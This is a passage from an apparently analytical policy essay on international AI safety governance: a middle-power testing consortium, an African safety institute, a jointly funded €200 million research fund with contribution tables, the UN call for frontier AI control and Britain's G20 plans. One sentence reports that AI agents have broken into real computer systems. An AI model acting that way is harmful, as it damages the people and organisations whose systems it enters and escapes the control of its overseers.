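Another weakness is that most national regulators have little to enforce. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers rules in 19 countries and the EU, none of which hosts a frontier developer. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were legally binding, and none of the laws outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated.

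The threat of losing chips would discourage most countries from leaving the agency. It would not work on the United States, whose companies design most of the leading chips, and it would work less well on China as Chinese factories improve. If the United States left, the other members would lose their main means of punishing anyone else.

Governments could start with something smaller that would need no inspectors or chip agreement. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposed a common framework for testing frontier models, which governments would develop with the UN's scientific panel. The Network already has much of the necessary experience, but agreement would be slower with all 193 UN members involved.

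### A consortium of countries without frontier developers

The United States and China build almost all of the most capable models. Schwab and colleagues call a country a "middle power" if it has no frontier developer but its market or regulations influence how companies release their models. France and Canada are borderline cases, since Mistral AI and Cohere both train general-purpose models, but neither company had trained one large enough to make it a frontier developer.

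These countries could form a consortium to test models together, report serious incidents in the same way and agree on what developers must show before selling to them. Schwab and colleagues think the countries can't write treaties that bind the leading companies, but can build the practical systems any such treaty would need. Incident reporting would be a good place to begin. In October 2026 the British government was considering a law requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026), so members could agree on one reporting form before each country writes its own.

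A group without the United States and China would have no frontier models of its own to study. Its testers could still buy access to released models and download open-weight ones. That would be enough to study how well safeguards work in different languages, how people misuse chatbots or how agents fail in real offices, but not to find a dangerous ability before a model is released.

To get companies to agree to early testing, the consortium would need bargaining power. If its members together were a large enough market, a company might agree in order to keep selling there. Researchers disagree about how far this would work. Schwab and colleagues cite one argument that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and change only the paperwork for each market, so strict rules in one place don't make the model safer. They also cite the opposite argument about the EU's code of practice for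 general-purpose AI. The code's safety measures apply to the model itself, and changing a model for each market would cost so much that a company might adopt the European standard everywhere.

The second argument is more convincing for requirements such as removing weapons material from training data, which a developer can't easily do for one country alone. The first is more convincing for reports and disclosures. A consortium should therefore use its influence to secure a few requirements that change the model.

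A consortium of this kind could survive most departures because no member would own anything the others need. It might not survive losing Britain or Singapore, which have done most of the work in the Network's joint tests. Other members would need to learn to run the tests themselves, perhaps by sending staff to the British and Singaporean institutes.

### An institute for Africa

Kenya belongs to the Network, but Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, found no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa. Only 26.8 per cent of the African states they had data for showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

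One proposal is to create an African AI Safety Institute, a yearly forum under the African Union, and an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages. Testing in these languages would fill a gap, since the Network has already seen safeguards fail in Kiswahili.

An African institute would need steady access to computing power, which is scarce on the continent, though it would not need to train large models. It could begin with released and open-weight models and ask developers for early access later. African Union members could own it jointly, with offices in several countries so that no single government could close it.

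Funding is the difficult part. Segun and colleagues worry about African dependence on both American and Chinese companies, so a grant from either side could weaken the institute's independence. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping promised cooperation in Africa through the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) describes as a rival to American-led efforts. A fixed payment from a fund with many members would protect the institute's independence better than a large gift from one member.

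### A common fund of €200 million a year

Belfield thinks the new institutions in these proposals could take years or even decades to build, which is too long to wait in this field. A fund could start much sooner, with a memorandum and a call for proposals, while governments negotiated something binding. The Alignment Project planned to choose its winners within four months of launching.

Suppose that the Network's eight national members other than the United States set up a fund with Germany, which decided in June to create its own institute. They agree to pay €200 million a year between them, in proportion to the size of their economies. Each country's payment is:

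Payment = €200 million × (country's economy ÷ all members' economies)

The German economy is worth about $5.0 trillion and the nine together about $23.4 trillion, so Germany would pay 5.0 ÷ 23.4 of the total, or €42.7 million. The table uses approximate figures for 2025.

| Country | Economy ($ trillion) | Yearly payment (€ million) | Payment if Germany leaves and the others fill the gap | Payment if the United States joins all nine |
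|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 5.0 | 42.7 | – | 18.5 |
| Japan | 4.3 | 36.8 | 46.7 | 15.9 |
| United Kingdom | 4.0 | 34.2 | 43.5 | 14.8 |
| France | 3.4 | 29.1 | 37.0 | 12.6 |
| Canada | 2.3 | 19.7 | 25.0 | 8.5 |
| South Korea | 1.9 | 16.2 | 20.7 | 7.0 |
| Australia | 1.8 | 15.4 | 19.6 | 6.7 |
| Singapore | 0.6 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| Kenya | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| United States | 30.6 | – | – | 113.3 |

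These are small sums for rich countries. Britain's €34 million is about £29 million, or 1.4 per cent of what its government set aside this year for EU programmes and the guarantee. Canada's share of about €20 million a year is less than a quarter of what it is investing in Bengio's work.

The fund might spend €150 million of its income on research grants, €30 million on computing power and €20 million on joint tests, staff exchanges and a small office. If its grants were the same average size as the Alignment Project's, €150 million would pay for about 280 projects a year, nearly five times as many as the Alignment Project funded in its first round.

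If Germany left, the fund would lose €42.7 million a year, or 21 per cent of its income. The other contributors would have to pay 27 per cent more to keep the budget the same, and some finance ministries would refuse. The fund would then have to cut its next round of grants, but it could still protect the projects it had already promised to support.

Suppose the fund pays each grant in three equal yearly instalments. At the end of any year it would still owe researchers €150 million, with €100 million due the next year and €50 million the year after. If the rules made a departing country pay its share of grants already signed, Germany would owe €21 million in the first year after leaving and €11 million in the second. Every existing project could finish, and the other members would have two years to decide how much of Germany's contribution to replace.

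Adding the United States would more than halve everyone else's payments, but the fund would then depend on one government for 57 per cent of its income. If the United States later left, the remaining members' bills would rise to 2.3 times their previous level. If its share were capped at 22 per cent, the others would pay €156 million between them, and an American departure would raise their bills by about 28 per cent. Smaller members would pay more while the United States belonged, in exchange for a much smaller increase if it left.

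The members would also argue about whose researchers win grants. Suppose that British teams won a third of the grants, worth €50 million, after their government had paid in €34 million. A member whose researchers won little would soon ask why it was paying for British laboratories. A Horizon-style refund would settle some of these complaints but add paperwork to a small fund. It would be simpler to spend part of the budget on computing power and joint tests that every member can use, since each country would then get something back even in a year when its researchers win nothing.

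### Who signed the call at the UN

Finland and Norway launched a declaration, the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, at the UN on 21 September 2026. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lists its endorsers, including the leaders of Germany, Spain, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. Five of the Network's ten members are represented: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU, through the president of the European Commission. The governments of the other five members, the UK, the US, France, Japan and South Korea, are not on the published lists, and neither is China's.

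The signatories want companies to test models before releasing them and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation" (Asianet Newsable, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*, 2026). The new international institution they ask UN members to explore would also bring governments together when a model passes an agreed level of ability.

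None of this is binding. The signatories did not say what level of ability would trigger a meeting, and they promised no money. The request about scientific expertise is the most useful for research, because a common fund could meet it without waiting for a new UN body.

The United States rejected the idea the day after the launch, when President Trump told the General Assembly that it would oppose any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Karadeglija reports. Many analysts doubt that a global standards body would have much effect without American and Chinese support, according to reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου*, a Greek summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Most of the countries pressing for such a body use AI systems that other countries build.

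American companies were more open to the idea. In the same week Sam Altman of OpenAI told the UN that democratic governments, not just laboratories in San Francisco, should make the most important decisions about AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested that the Security Council could ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons and set up evaluations to track global progress. Neither could commit the American government, but both companies could give a consortium's testers access if the government allowed it.

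Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued in March that rapid progress might only become possible in a crisis. Since then AI agents have broken into real computer systems. These incidents led about 20 leaders to sign a statement within weeks that mentioned such cases, but none of them announced a budget for a new institution.

### Britain's chance at the G20

Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, from the United States in December 2026. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants its leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI when they meet there on 27 and 28 November 2027.

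10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims. People should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. The British institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami this month. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries. That offer could grow into a shared testing service if someone paid for it.

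The British institute warned in a letter that there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The letter gave Burnham a strong case for more research. Burnham admitted that the world could not wait until the summit to act.

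Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use the G20 presidency to lead on global safeguards but needs both the United States and China on board. The G20 is a good place to try, because both are members and it has kept a cooperative tone on AI through some very tense years. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) describes an analysis of 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024, none of which used the language of competition, race or rivalry about AI. But polite wording is easy for governments to agree to, and the AI principles that the G20 adopted in 2019 are not binding.

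British officials seem to be preparing for a smaller agreement. *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, enikos.gr's Greek summary of a Politico report, quotes a senior figure who wants something close to a "coalition of the willing". Burnham will probably begin private talks rather than make any big move in Miami, where Trump hands over the G20 presidency.

Chatham House is right if the aim is to control how companies develop AI, because rules that left out the United States and China would miss nearly all the frontier developers. But a research fund could start without either country. Seven of the nine countries in the example budget belong to the G20, and none of them needs American or Chinese permission to pay into a fund. Britain could seek a compact from the whole G20 and, at the same summit, invite willing members to start the fund, leaving places open for the United States and China.

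Horizon Europe ends five weeks after the Manchester meeting, and the next EU programme may well start late. If the new fund made its first grants in early 2028, British safety researchers would still have some money to work with foreign partners while waiting for new terms with the EU.
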